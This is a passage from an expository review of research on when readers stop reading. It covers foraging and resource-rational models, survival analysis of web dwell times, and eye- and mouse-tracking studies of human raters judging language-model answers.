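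Shubi and Berzak also have more direct evidence that readers respond to the value of what remains. They showed other readers the question in advance and marked the part of the paragraph, 32 words on average, that contained the information needed to answer it. These readers spent about as long per word on the marked part as people reading without a question, but 60 milliseconds less per word before it and 48 milliseconds less after it. Their time per word also fell faster after the marked part than in ordinary reading. Position alone would not produce that pattern, because the marked part came at different places in different paragraphs.

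These readers sped up after finding what they needed but did not necessarily leave. When they looked back from the final part of the paragraph, they mostly stayed within that part, but they returned to the marked part more often than ordinary readers did. In *OneStop*, a later dataset of 360 readers, people who knew the questions in advance spent 23.1 minutes on the articles, compared with 28.9 in ordinary reading, although they had also spent 3.5 minutes reading the questions beforehand.

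In their satisficing account, Duggan and Payne do not specify how readers measure their rate of gain or set the threshold, and they infer that the patch is a paragraph. Treating paragraphs as patches would not by itself explain why readers also favour early paragraphs and early pages. Duggan and Payne suggest that later paragraphs may repeat earlier ones, that writers may put important material first, or that readers may judge the paragraph, page and document at the same time and raise the threshold after a disappointing start. Each explanation is reasonable, but with so many available, the account could fit almost any decline in reading.

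Duggan and Payne expect time pressure to raise the threshold, while *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes the threshold as lower for a reader who is short of time. Both describe a reader who abandons unproductive text sooner, which requires a higher threshold, meaning a higher minimum rate of information gain. For a stricter test, researchers would have to define the threshold and the patch in advance and predict from the content when each reader will leave.

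### Stopping when learning seems to slow

In 2005, Metcalfe and Kornell proposed a related account of studying, in which learners stop when they feel their rate of learning fall. A student memorising a difficult word keeps going while she senses progress and gives up when further effort seems to achieve nothing. A reader cannot observe the gain function directly, but she could plausibly monitor how fast she feels she is learning. She may misjudge this and stay too long with a smoothly written passage because it feels more instructive than it is.

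On this account, a reader leaves a text only when she has almost stopped learning from it, so the other texts don't affect when she leaves. A satisficer with little time leaves while she is still learning, because she can learn faster elsewhere. The two accounts' predictions should therefore differ most clearly under a tight time limit. Without a limit, a reader loses little by continuing until she stops making progress.

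Studies of memorising show that time limits change people's priorities. Wilkinson and colleagues report that a review of 19 studies found people spent more time on harder items in 35 of 46 conditions, but most of these studies set no time limit. Later experiments with time pressure, including Metcalfe and Kornell's, found that people concentrated on easier items. Most of this research used words or pairs of words, and participants usually knew which items were hard before they started, whereas readers of the heart texts had to find this out as they read.

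Neither Wilkinson and colleagues nor Duggan and Payne asked readers how fast they felt they were learning. Researchers could collect these judgements during reading and check whether people leave soon after their perceived rate of learning drops. They would also need to measure actual learning, because a reader who leaves when progress seems to stop might have learned a lot from the next paragraph.

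### Reading as a resource-rational choice

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, replace the threshold with a broader calculation. A resource-rational reader makes the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Their model simulates a reader who tries to understand as much as possible while limiting the time and effort of eye movements.

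The program makes decisions at three levels. Within a word, it decides which letters to look at and when it has seen enough to recognise the word. Within a sentence, it can read the next word, skip ahead, go back or stop. Within the text, it can continue to the next sentence, return to an earlier one or stop. It sees only part of the text at a time and forgets some of what it has read, so it relies on estimates of what the words mean and how well they fit together. Bai and colleagues trained each level by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

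The program learns during training when to stop, rather than being given a threshold. It stops when the predicted benefit of reading on is too small to justify the extra reading. In principle, this solves the problem of the late bend in the gain function, because the program can continue through a dull stretch if the predicted benefit of later sentences is large enough.

For short time limits, the model predicts more skipping, less going back and wider coverage at the expense of detail. Bai and colleagues tested this with 39 people who read texts for 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The averages for the shortest and longest limits were:

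| Measure | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 192 words per minute | 166 words per minute |
| Share of words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of going back to earlier words | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 59% | 83% |
| Free recall score | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The program's behaviour changed in the same directions as the readers'. However, readers given a third of the time read only 16% faster, which works out to about 96 words in 30 seconds, compared with 249 in 90. Skipping more and going back less therefore made up for little of the lost time. Bai and colleagues' maps of gaze also show people covering less of the text when time was short.

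Bai and colleagues also ran altered versions of the program. One with unlimited memory understood more than people did and went back less. Other versions discounted future rewards, counting a reward $n$ steps ahead at only $\gamma^n$ of its value. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.6% of its value. When the part of the program that moves between sentences used this discount, the program read only the beginning of the text and understood less than people did.

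Bai and colleagues take these failures as evidence that people also plan ahead within realistic limits. But none of the alternatives used a simple satisficing rule, so the comparison does not show that such a rule would fit the data worse. Readers in the experiment were also trying to understand a single text and had no other text to move to.

The preference for coverage depends partly on how Bai and colleagues define success. They base the final reward on the geometric mean of how well the program has understood each sentence. If it understands two sentences at levels $c_1$ and $c_2$, its comprehension score is

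$$\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$$

Two sentences with comprehension levels of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3, while two at 0.5 give a score of 0.5, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 0.5. One sentence with a very low level therefore lowers the score a lot, so the program can score higher by spreading its reading across sentences. A person choosing between two answers may have no reason to do this, because she can choose without understanding every sentence.

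## What browsing records show about leaving a page

Browsing records cover millions of visits by people who chose what to read and could leave at any time. They are much less detailed than laboratory recordings, often showing only which page someone opened and when they opened the next one. Researchers analyze these times using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that describes how long patients live or machine parts last. A visit "survives" until the visitor leaves the page.

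### Reading time as survival

Let $S(t)$ be the share of visitors who are still on a page $t$ seconds after arriving. Plotted against time, this is the survival curve, which starts at 1 and falls as people leave. The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the chance of leaving in the next moment for someone who is still there:

$$h(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

If 100 people open a page and 10 leave in the first second, the hazard is about 10% per second. If 10 people remain a minute later and one leaves in the next second, the hazard is again about 10% per second, although far fewer people left in that second.

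The Weibull distribution is a family of survival curves that engineers often use for equipment failures. It has two parameters, a scale $s$ and a shape $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale is the time by which about 63% of visitors have left. The shape determines how the hazard changes. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises with time. If $k$ is below 1, it falls, which is called negative aging. For example, with $k = 0.7$ and $s = 70$ seconds:

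| Time since arrival | Visitors still on the page | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95% | 3.6% per second |
| 5 seconds | 85% | 2.2% per second |
| 30 seconds | 58% | 1.3% per second |
| 60 seconds | 41% | 1.0% per second |
| 180 seconds | 14% | 0.8% per second |

Half the visitors leave within about 41 seconds. Of those still there after a minute, half stay at least another 76 seconds, so someone who has already spent a minute on the page will typically stay longer from then on than someone who has just arrived.

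The hazard of leaving a web page mostly falls as the visit goes on, whereas the patch model would lead us to expect it to rise. Charnov's forager leaves at the one best moment, so the hazard is zero until then. Real readers are less exact, but if a page yields less the longer they read, they should become more ready to leave. Players in the fishing game became more ready to leave the longer they waited for a catch.

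### Negative aging on 205,873 pages

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time* (Liu, White and Dumais, 2010). The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, used two weeks of records from people in the United States who had agreed to let a browser plug-in log the pages they visited. They counted the time spent on a page as the time between opening it and opening the next one. To estimate $k$ and $s$ accurately for each page, they kept only pages with at least 10,000 visits, which left 205,873 pages and more than two billion visits.

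The shape $k$ was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages, so negative aging was almost universal. On 80% of the pages, the scale was 70 seconds or less, so at least 63% of visitors to those pages had left within 70 seconds. Liu and colleagues compared the Weibull curve with a curve that has a constant hazard, which an earlier method for ranking web pages had assumed. They fitted both curves to four fifths of the visits to each page and tested them on the rest. The Weibull curve fitted better on about 86% of the pages. This is good evidence against a constant hazard, but they did not test the Weibull curve against other curves with a changing hazard.

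"Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time" explains negative aging, the drop in a visitor's chance of leaving as she stays longer, as "screen-and-glean" behaviour. A visitor first skims a page to judge whether it is worth reading, and she is likely to leave at this stage. If she decides it is, she reads for what she needs and is less likely to leave. This fits with information scent, since a visitor would use the headings and opening lines to screen the page.

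Negative aging was stronger for some topics than others. The median $k$ was 0.65 for pages about education and 0.80 for pages about vehicles. Finance, science and computers were towards the lower end, and travel and relationships were towards the higher end. At these medians, the hazard of leaving a typical education page is about 2.4 times as high at 5 seconds as at 60 seconds, compared with about 1.65 times for a typical vehicle page. Liu and colleagues suggest that people screen less entertaining pages more harshly.

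### How a mixture of readers produces the same curve

Screen-and-glean is a claim about how each reader changes during a visit. But the overall hazard can fall even if no reader changes. Suppose that half the visitors to a page only want to check something and leave at a steady 10% per second. The other half have come to read and leave at a steady 1% per second. The overall hazard is then

$$h(t) = \frac{0.10\,e^{-0.10t} + 0.01\,e^{-0.01t}}{e^{-0.10t} + e^{-0.01t}}$$

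| Time since arrival | Share of remaining visitors who came to check something | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50% | 5.5% per second |
| 10 seconds | 29% | 3.6% per second |
| 30 seconds | 6% | 1.6% per second |
| 60 seconds | 0.4% | 1.0% per second |

The overall hazard falls because the people who are quick to leave do so first, and those who remain were likely to stay from the start. An analyst who saw only the last column could easily mistake this for visitors becoming more committed as they read.

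The same effect can hide a rising hazard. Let $h_i(t)$ be visitor $i$'s own hazard. Taking the average and the variance over everyone still on the page at time $t$, the slope of the overall hazard is

$$h'(t) = \text{average of } h_i'(t) \;-\; \text{variance of } h_i(t)$$

The variance can't be negative, so differences between visitors always pull the overall hazard down. In the example, they initially pull it down by about 0.2 percentage points each second. If every visitor's own hazard rose by 0.1 percentage points per second as she used up the page, the overall hazard would still fall at first. So negative aging is compatible with readers who behave roughly as the patch model predicts.

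Liu and colleagues fitted each page separately, so differences between pages cannot have produced their result. But they combined all the visitors to each page, who can have very different purposes. Either explanation could also account for the differences between topics. People may screen education pages harshly, or those pages may attract a wider mixture of visitors, from pupils checking a date to adults studying a subject.

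Other records suggest that visits do differ in kind. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application* (2020) covers about 3.25 million visits by 12,000 users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, over two weeks. It measures the time from tapping an article to returning to the list. These times peak at about 0.2 seconds and again at about 2 seconds, and 28% of visits lasted 5 seconds or less. Nobody can evaluate an article in 0.2 seconds, so many of the visits around the first peak were presumably accidental taps. In visits around the second peak, people may have been deciding whether to read the article.

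The Weibull curve may also describe the first seconds badly. When $k$ is below 1, it implies that the most common moment to leave is the instant of arrival. In *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019), the most common visit length was short but above zero, and very short visits were more common for entertainment news than for other categories. The hazard has to rise before it falls to produce such a peak. It does so in a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Von der Weth and Hauswirth (2014), in *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior*, mention earlier research in which the log-normal fitted reading times better than other curves.

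The most direct challenge to screen-and-glean comes from a study of Wikipedia. In *Dwelling on Wikipedia*, TeBlunthuis, Bayer and Vasileva (2019) compared statistical models of reading time on the site. They expected to find screen-and-glean and based one of their hypotheses on it, but the comparison did not support it. Wikipedia is only one site, and its readers may screen articles less because they already know what sort of page to expect.

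Researchers could test the two explanations better by separating visits according to purpose, or by following the same people over many visits. If the mixture explanation is right, negative aging should weaken within each group. For later work, Liu and colleagues proposed dividing visits by how people reached the page, such as through a search result or an advertisement, and fitting mixtures of several Weibull curves. Their records show that the visitors who remain on a page are progressively less likely to leave, but not that any one visitor becomes less likely to leave.

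### How much of a page people could have read

TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured reading time on Wikipedia in a 0.1% sample of page views from November 2017 to October 2018. Their timer ran only while the page was visible. A typical view lasted about 30 seconds, which is long enough to read about 125 words at 250 words per minute. Those words would take up less than 1,000 of the 20,000 bytes in the article they used as an example. Some of the 20,000 bytes are formatting that readers never see, but a typical visitor still can't have read more than a small part of such an article.

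People stayed only slightly longer on longer articles. Doubling an article's length multiplied the predicted reading time by about 1.2, from 25 seconds for an article of 10,000 bytes to 30 seconds for one of 20,000. At the same reading speed, the share of the article a reader could have read fell by 40%. The link was even weaker in the Gunosy records, where the correlation between an article's height on the screen and the time spent on it was only 0.088. If most people had read to the end, longer articles should have taken noticeably more time. However, a few very long visits can distort this kind of correlation.

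TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found longer reading times in the Global South than in the Global North, especially on desktop computers. For desktop page views other than the last in a session, their model predicted about 25 seconds in a country one standard deviation below the average on the United Nations' Human Development Index, and 18 seconds in a country one standard deviation above it. An earlier survey had found that readers in the Global South were more likely to say they wanted to understand a topic in depth. This difference in purpose would explain the gap, and the mixture explanation also depends on readers having different purposes. But the study did not account for whether people were reading in their first language, and those reading in a second language may need more time.

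Owen (2018), writing for Nieman Lab, reports a study in which Grinberg measured how information builds up through the text of news articles. The measure predicted reader engagement well. On sports and financial sites, articles that withheld information at the beginning tended to be read for longer. This agrees with the marginal value theorem's prediction that readers leave sooner when the main point comes first. But on a magazine site, articles gave a lot of information early and people still read for a long time. Those readers may have wanted something other than the main facts, such as the story or the writing. Publishers also choose how to structure each article, so subject matter may explain part of the pattern on the sports and financial sites.

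How far someone scrolled is a better measure of what they could have seen than how long they stayed, but it doesn't show what they read. A visitor who scrolls to the bottom to find the comments passes every paragraph on the way. Scroll depth, like word coverage, can't be used to distinguish reading from skipping without a measure of how long each part of the text was on the screen.

### Glances within a news feed

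An eye-tracking experiment applied the same survival analysis on a much smaller scale, to single items on a screen. University students browsed two news feeds for as long as they liked, one with a single column, as on a phone, and one with several columns. Each item showed a headline and sometimes a picture or a short description. A visit lasted from the moment a student's gaze landed on an item until it moved elsewhere. The results for the 18 students in the analysis were:

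| Measure | Single column | Several columns |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a visit | 1.54 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| Estimated share of visits longer than 1 second | 47% to 53% | 28% to 33% |
| Items visited more than once | about 58% | 76% |
| Shape $k$ (90% credible interval) | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Students moved on sooner when more items were within easy reach, which agrees with the theorem's prediction that people leave sooner when switching is easier. The layouts also differed in other ways, including how many items were visible and how complicated the page looked, so ease of switching may not be the only cause. Students stayed longer on items with more detail.

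Negative aging was weak in the single column and nearly absent with several columns. Differences between students, and in how much there was to read in each item, pull the overall hazard down over time. So if the overall hazard stayed almost flat, the hazard within a typical visit was probably rising. This is an inference from the slope equation, because the experiment did not estimate a separate hazard for each student and item. It suggests that people may well become more ready to leave a few lines of text as they read them.

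The high share of repeat visits also affects how we should define leaving. Students often looked away from an item and came back to it later. A person comparing two answers side by side can return just as easily, so her first move to the other answer shouldn't count as her final departure.

### When a summary appears above the search results

A summary written by a language model gives people a new reason to stop early. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing records of 900 US adults during March 2025. The records included 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. The median summary was 67 words long, so most people could read one in about 16 seconds. After seeing the results page, people acted as follows:

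| What the user did next | With an AI summary | Without an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

One simple interpretation from foraging theory is that a summary immediately gives users part of what they wanted, so opening another page adds less but still takes time. Users also rarely clicked the summary's own sources, which fits the diet rule that people ignore items with low profitability. Most users did not check a summary by following its links, though they may have checked it another way.

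The summaries may not have caused all of the difference, because they appeared more often for some kinds of search than for others. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", and for 53% of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question with a short answer may be more likely to stop after the results page even without a summary, since ordinary results also show short extracts. To estimate the effect of the summaries, researchers would have to compare the same searches with and without them, choosing at random which users see them.

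Pew Research Center also could not be certain who saw a summary, because the browsing records contained the searches and the addresses visited but not the results pages. It therefore reran the searches between 7 and 17 April and assumed that users had seen similar pages in March. Google may have shown some of them a different summary, or none. Pew also counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for as little as five seconds, although that person might have been continuing the same task in another app.

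### Time on a page is not always reading time

Most browsing records overstate how long people read because people leave pages open when they aren't reading them. Von der Weth and Hauswirth used a browser add-on that recorded which tab was visible and whether the user was active. Among the 30 most active users, more than 6% of loaded pages were never visible. People often opened several search results in background tabs, found what they wanted in one of the first and closed the rest unseen. Google's pages were visible for only 19.7% of the time they were open, compared with 54.5% for Facebook's. The 30 users were probably mostly academics, so these figures may not apply to everyone, but the problem is large enough to affect estimates of reading time.

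Forgotten tabs can also create negative aging. Suppose that 90% of visitors read a page and leave at a steady 3% per second, while the other 10% open it in a tab and forget about it. The hazard starts at 2.7% per second and falls to 1.8% after one minute and 0.6% after two. By then, four out of five of the pages still open are forgotten tabs. Liu and colleagues ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, which would limit the longest of these visits but not one in which someone ignored the tab for five minutes while using another.

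The gap between page loads also can't measure time on the last page of a session, because no later page load marks its end. Liu and colleagues had to discard these visits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who could time them, found that people stayed longer on the last page than on earlier ones. The last page may often be where people find what they were looking for. Discarding last pages would exclude most reading sessions on Wikipedia, since *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that most consist of a single page. It also reports that 22% of the gaps between a reader's consecutive page loads are longer than an hour. The median gap is 74 seconds, more than twice the typical 30 seconds for which TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a page visible, though the two figures come from different periods and samples.

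Tracking activity only partly solves the problem. The add-on counted users as inactive after a minute without input, so it could record someone as having stopped when they were reading a long paragraph without touching the mouse. It would also count someone as active if they moved the mouse over a page they were ignoring.

Even a perfect record of reading time would not show why someone left a page. One visitor might open a page about a medicine, find the correct dose in the second line and close the page after 8 seconds. Another might see that it is about the wrong medicine and also close it after 8 seconds. Their records would be identical, although the page helped only the first visitor. Long visits are just as ambiguous, since people linger on both interesting and confusing pages.

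### Why a rater is not an ordinary visitor

A visitor who doesn't like a page can leave without giving an opinion, but a rater has to return a judgement before she can move on. If she stops reading an answer after 5 seconds, she still has to decide whether the other answer is better, and she may go back to the first to do so. Her record should therefore include at least two kinds of event, looking away from an answer and submitting a choice, each with its own hazard.

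Raters also have less reason to screen a text for personal relevance. Web visitors choose a page because they hope it will meet a need, and they can leave at once if it won't, which may account for many of the departures in the first few seconds. A rater has to judge answers to a prompt that someone else chose, even if the subject bores her, so such early departures may be less common among raters. After the first few seconds, she may leave earlier than an interested visitor would, because she needs only enough information to choose between the answers. Browsing records cannot show how these differences balance out. Recordings of raters' gaze and mouse movements are much more direct evidence.

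The mixture problem does apply to raters. Suppose half of a developer's raters stop reading an answer at a steady rate of 10% per second and the other half at 1%. After a minute, about one in 400 of the hasty raters is still reading, compared with 55% of the patient ones. Nearly all the judgements that take account of the later paragraphs come from the patient half. If only one person judges each pair, whether anyone reads the end of an answer depends largely on which rater received it.

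The raters in this example aren't screening answers, but a developer who sees only the overall curve might think they are and conclude that answers need better openings. It would help more to assign long answers to the patient raters or change how the hasty ones are paid. Unlike most researchers working with web records, a developer can track which rater judged which pair and estimate a separate hazard for each rater.

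## Recordings of raters reading model answers

Three datasets record people as they read and judge model answers. De Langis and colleagues built PreferRead, which tracks reading with the mouse. IFLLM, the dataset behind *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, adds gaze estimated from a webcam. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected with an eye tracker in a laboratory.

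| | PreferRead | IFLLM | OASST-ETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 59 | 24 |
| Material | 1,000 pairs of answers, three raters per pair | 1,336 exchanges, 695 of them with two answers | 360 prompts with two answers each |
| Measure of attention | Mouse uncovering blurred text | Webcam gaze and mouse position | Laboratory eye tracker |
| Length of answers | 136 words on average, 338 at most | From short to long enough to need scrolling | 58 words on average |
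| Layout | Two answers side by side | One answer, or two side by side | One answer at a time |

None of these studies closely matches the task of a rater comparing two 800-word answers. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items in their source data, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues chose answers that fit on their display. Only IFLLM includes answers that people had to scroll through.

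### Skipping in PreferRead

De Langis and colleagues recruited raters through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The text stayed blurred until a rater moved the mouse over it. A word counted as read if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters read an average of 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts.

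Raters did not necessarily leave 45% of each answer unread, because people take in short or predictable words without stopping on them. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' laboratory, participants never looked directly at about half of the words, although the answers averaged only 58 words and participants had little to gain by stopping early.

The better evidence for early stopping is that raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end, particularly in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues conclude from this that raters often decide early. Some of this rise would probably appear in any reading, since people also speed up as they go down a page when reading normally. PreferRead has no comparison group that read the same answers without having to choose, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from the task.

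Raters skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected answers and 15.63 in chosen ones. De Langis and colleagues give the unit as words but don't define skipping. If raters dwelt on 55% of a 136-word answer, the remaining 45% is about 61 words, far more than either average. The averages can't be percentages of the answer either, because both are well below 45%. Presumably the skipped words are only some of those that raters didn't dwell on.

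If these figures are word counts, raters skipped only about six more words in the answers they rejected than in the ones they chose, or about two seconds of reading at their pace of a third of a second per word. With nearly 3,000 trials, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test result implies that it had a standard deviation of about 39 words across trials. Unless a few extreme trials account for most of that variation, raters must have skipped more of the chosen answer than of the rejected one in a large minority of trials.

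The blurring probably affected how far people read, but it is hard to say whether they read more or less. It slows reading, as some people complained when de Langis and colleagues tried out the interface, and slower reading is a reason to stop earlier. In the invented document used to illustrate Charnov's theorem, with 15 seconds to switch documents, a reader should leave after taking 47% of the value, or 44% if she reads a quarter more slowly. Blurring also hides headings and other cues further down, so a rater can't glance ahead for the part she needs. On the other hand, de Langis and colleagues told the raters to read both answers carefully, and a few people liked the interface because the small window of clear text helped them concentrate.

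### Going back to an answer

In 54% of trials, the rater returned to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. Raters returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Among raters who went back, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this last return as a final check before submitting.

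They call these returns "re-reading", but they count any return of at least a second to the prompt or an answer, whether or not the rater reads the same words again. A rater who left the first answer halfway, tried the second and then came back to finish the first would count as re-reading the first. In foraging terms, she would be returning to a patch she had only partly used. The word-level recordings could distinguish reading the same words again from finishing an answer.

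The figures also leave some doubt about whether every rater looked at the prompt and both answers. If they all did, these rates of return would require an average of at least 2.9 moves per trial, but De Langis and colleagues report 2.47. Either some raters never spent a second on the prompt or on one of the answers, or the two measures count moves differently.

De Langis and colleagues found no relation between how similar two answers were and how often raters went back. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Similarity is only a rough measure of how hard the choice is, because two answers can be similar in meaning and still differ clearly in quality.

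### Coverage and agreement

The three raters of a pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.25. With two equally common options, that corresponds to any two raters agreeing on about five pairs in eight. Pairs of raters who agreed and pairs who disagreed compared as follows:

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | Reliable difference? |
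|---|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% | No |
| Time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds | Yes |
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 | Yes |

Going back was more common among raters who agreed, and moving back and forth between the two answers among those who disagreed. A single return may be a check, while repeated switching suggests the rater can't decide.

De Langis and colleagues take the equal coverage as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the ratings. This holds only if agreement is a good measure of quality. Two raters who both stop before reaching the error in an answer will agree and both be mistaken. The comparison also uses the average coverage of everything on the screen, which doesn't show whether the raters skipped the same part.

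### Longer answers, layout and individual habits

IFLLM is closer to ordinary chatbot use. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions on each, and judged every answer before asking the next question. The text was not blurred. About ten times a second, the researchers used webcam images to estimate where the workers were looking. They also recorded the mouse's position.

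Workers focused mainly on the early part of an answer, and increasingly so as answers grew longer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then looked again at earlier text, but they advanced more slowly through long answers.

Part of this difference may come from the method. The researchers stretched or compressed every recording to the same length before averaging, and the recordings include time spent rating and typing the next question. Suppose a worker reads four words per second, then spends 30 seconds rating and typing. Halfway through her recording, she has finished a 100-word answer but is only 65% of the way through a 400-word one, although she will read both to the end. Maps of total attention, which don't depend on this rescaling, also show more attention early in long answers. But the answer box shows the opening before anyone scrolls, so glances during rating or typing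 are likely to land there too.

Layout changed where people looked. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the following lines. The researchers conclude that the most-read part of an answer is not always its first words. Webcam error could also produce some of this pattern if the tracker's estimates drift towards the middle of the screen, near where lines on the left end and lines on the right start. Workers also went through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and when there was only one answer they finished early and went back over it.

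Individual workers differed sharply from these averages. Some read at a steady pace to the end, others read up to a point and then returned to what they had already seen, and some barely read the answer at all. An average path can therefore fail to match any worker's reading. For example, if half the workers read to the end of an answer and the other half stop a fifth of the way through, the average path ends 60% of the way through, even though no worker stopped there.

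The dataset probably understates skipping because the researchers removed people who skipped a lot. They flagged 39 of the 83 workers for having too little gaze inside the answer boxes or for seeing too little of the answers. They then read the summaries these workers had written of their conversations and removed 24 workers, who had done 9.4% of the tasks. This is a sensible way to get clean recordings, but while some of the flagged workers may have had poor webcams, others may have been raters who leave the ends of answers unread.

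The remaining workers also had reasons to read that many raters lack. They had chosen the topics and written the questions themselves, and they had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic.

### Predicting a choice from how someone read

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* also tests how well reading behaviour predicts which of two answers a worker prefers. The researchers trained several programs on part of the 695 comparisons and tested them on the rest. For the behavioural data they used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The programs predicted the following shares of choices correctly:

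| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training on these choices | 53% |
| Text only, small language model trained on these choices | 55% |
| All features of text and behaviour | 61% |
| The 50 most useful features | 64% |
| The same, without gaze | 63% |
| The same, without the mouse | 61% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Going from 55% to 64% means about 60 more correct predictions out of 695. This is a real gain in a task where the text alone is little help in predicting the outcome, perhaps because all the answers came from capable models and the workers didn't know the topics well enough to spot mistakes.

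The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later used to test the predictions. The 61% achieved with all features avoids that problem and may be the safer estimate. The researchers also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, which would make mouse movements more informative than in ordinary use.

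How far a worker read was one of the features that helped the program predict which answer she preferred. The further her gaze reached into the right-hand answer, the more likely the program was to predict that she preferred it, though the effect levelled off when she had read very little or a lot. However, the researchers measured distance in characters, so a worker who finished a long answer scored higher than one who finished a short answer. Raters often favour longer answers, which could explain part of this pattern. The number of seconds spent on each answer also helped, because people tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred.

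Behaviour was much less useful for predicting scores. When workers rated a single answer from 1 to 5, the same features accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The researchers point out that workers differ in how generously they score and seldom vary their scores within a session.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, score the results out of 10. The average score rose by 0.12 from its level before this training when the predictions came from text alone, and by 0.35 when they came from text and mouse movements. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' actual choices raised the average score by only 0.11, but the researchers used a different training method for those choices, so this doesn't show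 that predicted preferences are better than real ones.

### More time on the answers others had rejected

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern. Their participants saw a prompt and then two answers, one at a time. They rated each answer before moving on and chose between the two at the end. People spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. They also looked at the words in rejected answers more often, and their first look at a word lasted longer. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

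Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, OASST1, in which volunteers had ranked the answers. The participants' own choices matched those labels only 58% of the time, so in about two cases out of five the reader liked the "rejected" answer better. The finding therefore mainly concerns the kind of text that other people had ranked low.

A second analysis supports this interpretation. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same answers through a program that predicts eye movements from text alone. The program has no preferences, yet it also predicted more time per word for the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller and disappeared in the answers that all three assigned participants had judged. At least part of the extra time therefore probably comes from the wording, since awkward or confusing sentences take longer to read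 even when the reader doesn't mind them.

The results of the three studies do not directly contradict each other. A rater may read a poor answer slowly and still stop before the end. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured reading pace, while de Langis and colleagues measured which words raters skipped. Time spent on a word is also a poor guide to what the rater thought of it. In the beef-patty example, the rater spent the longest on the remark about weapons. The recording shows that she noticed it, but not whether it counted for or against the answer she chose.

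### Whether reading further makes people prefer an answer

Raters tend to read more of the answer they choose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. Raters might instead stop reading an answer for another reason, such as boredom or a layout that hides the rest, and then reject it because they never reached its best points.

The recordings would look the same whether raters read an answer further because they preferred it or preferred it because they had read it further. Suppose 100 raters each compare two answers. If they form a preference from the opening lines and then read the preferred answer further 60% of the time, 60 of them will have chosen the answer they read further. The number will be the same if they stop at random points and then favour the answer they read further 60% of the time. A developer could have every rater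 read both answers to the end. That would change the choices that depended on where raters happened to stop, but it would change the choices based on the opening lines only if something later in the text outweighed them.

The text itself could also lead a rater both to read further and to judge the answer better. If a well-organised answer is easier to follow, it may have both effects without either causing the other. Reading further also doesn't always raise a rater's opinion of an answer, since the next paragraph may contain a mistake.

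To find out whether reading affects preference, researchers would have to randomly influence how far people read. PreferRead's interface would make this fairly easy, because they could leave the last third of one randomly chosen answer unblurred. Raters would probably read more of that ending because it takes less effort. If they then chose that answer more or less often than half the time, the change in reading would be the likely cause, unless clear text is itself attractive. None of the three studies did anything like this. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters skip more of the answers they reject because they recognize early that those answers are worse. This seems more natural than the reverse explanation, that skipping leads to rejection, but their data do not rule out the reverse.

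### Diminishing returns or a decision already made

A rater may stop reading an answer early because she is getting less and less information from it, as a forager would, or because she has already decided on her rating.

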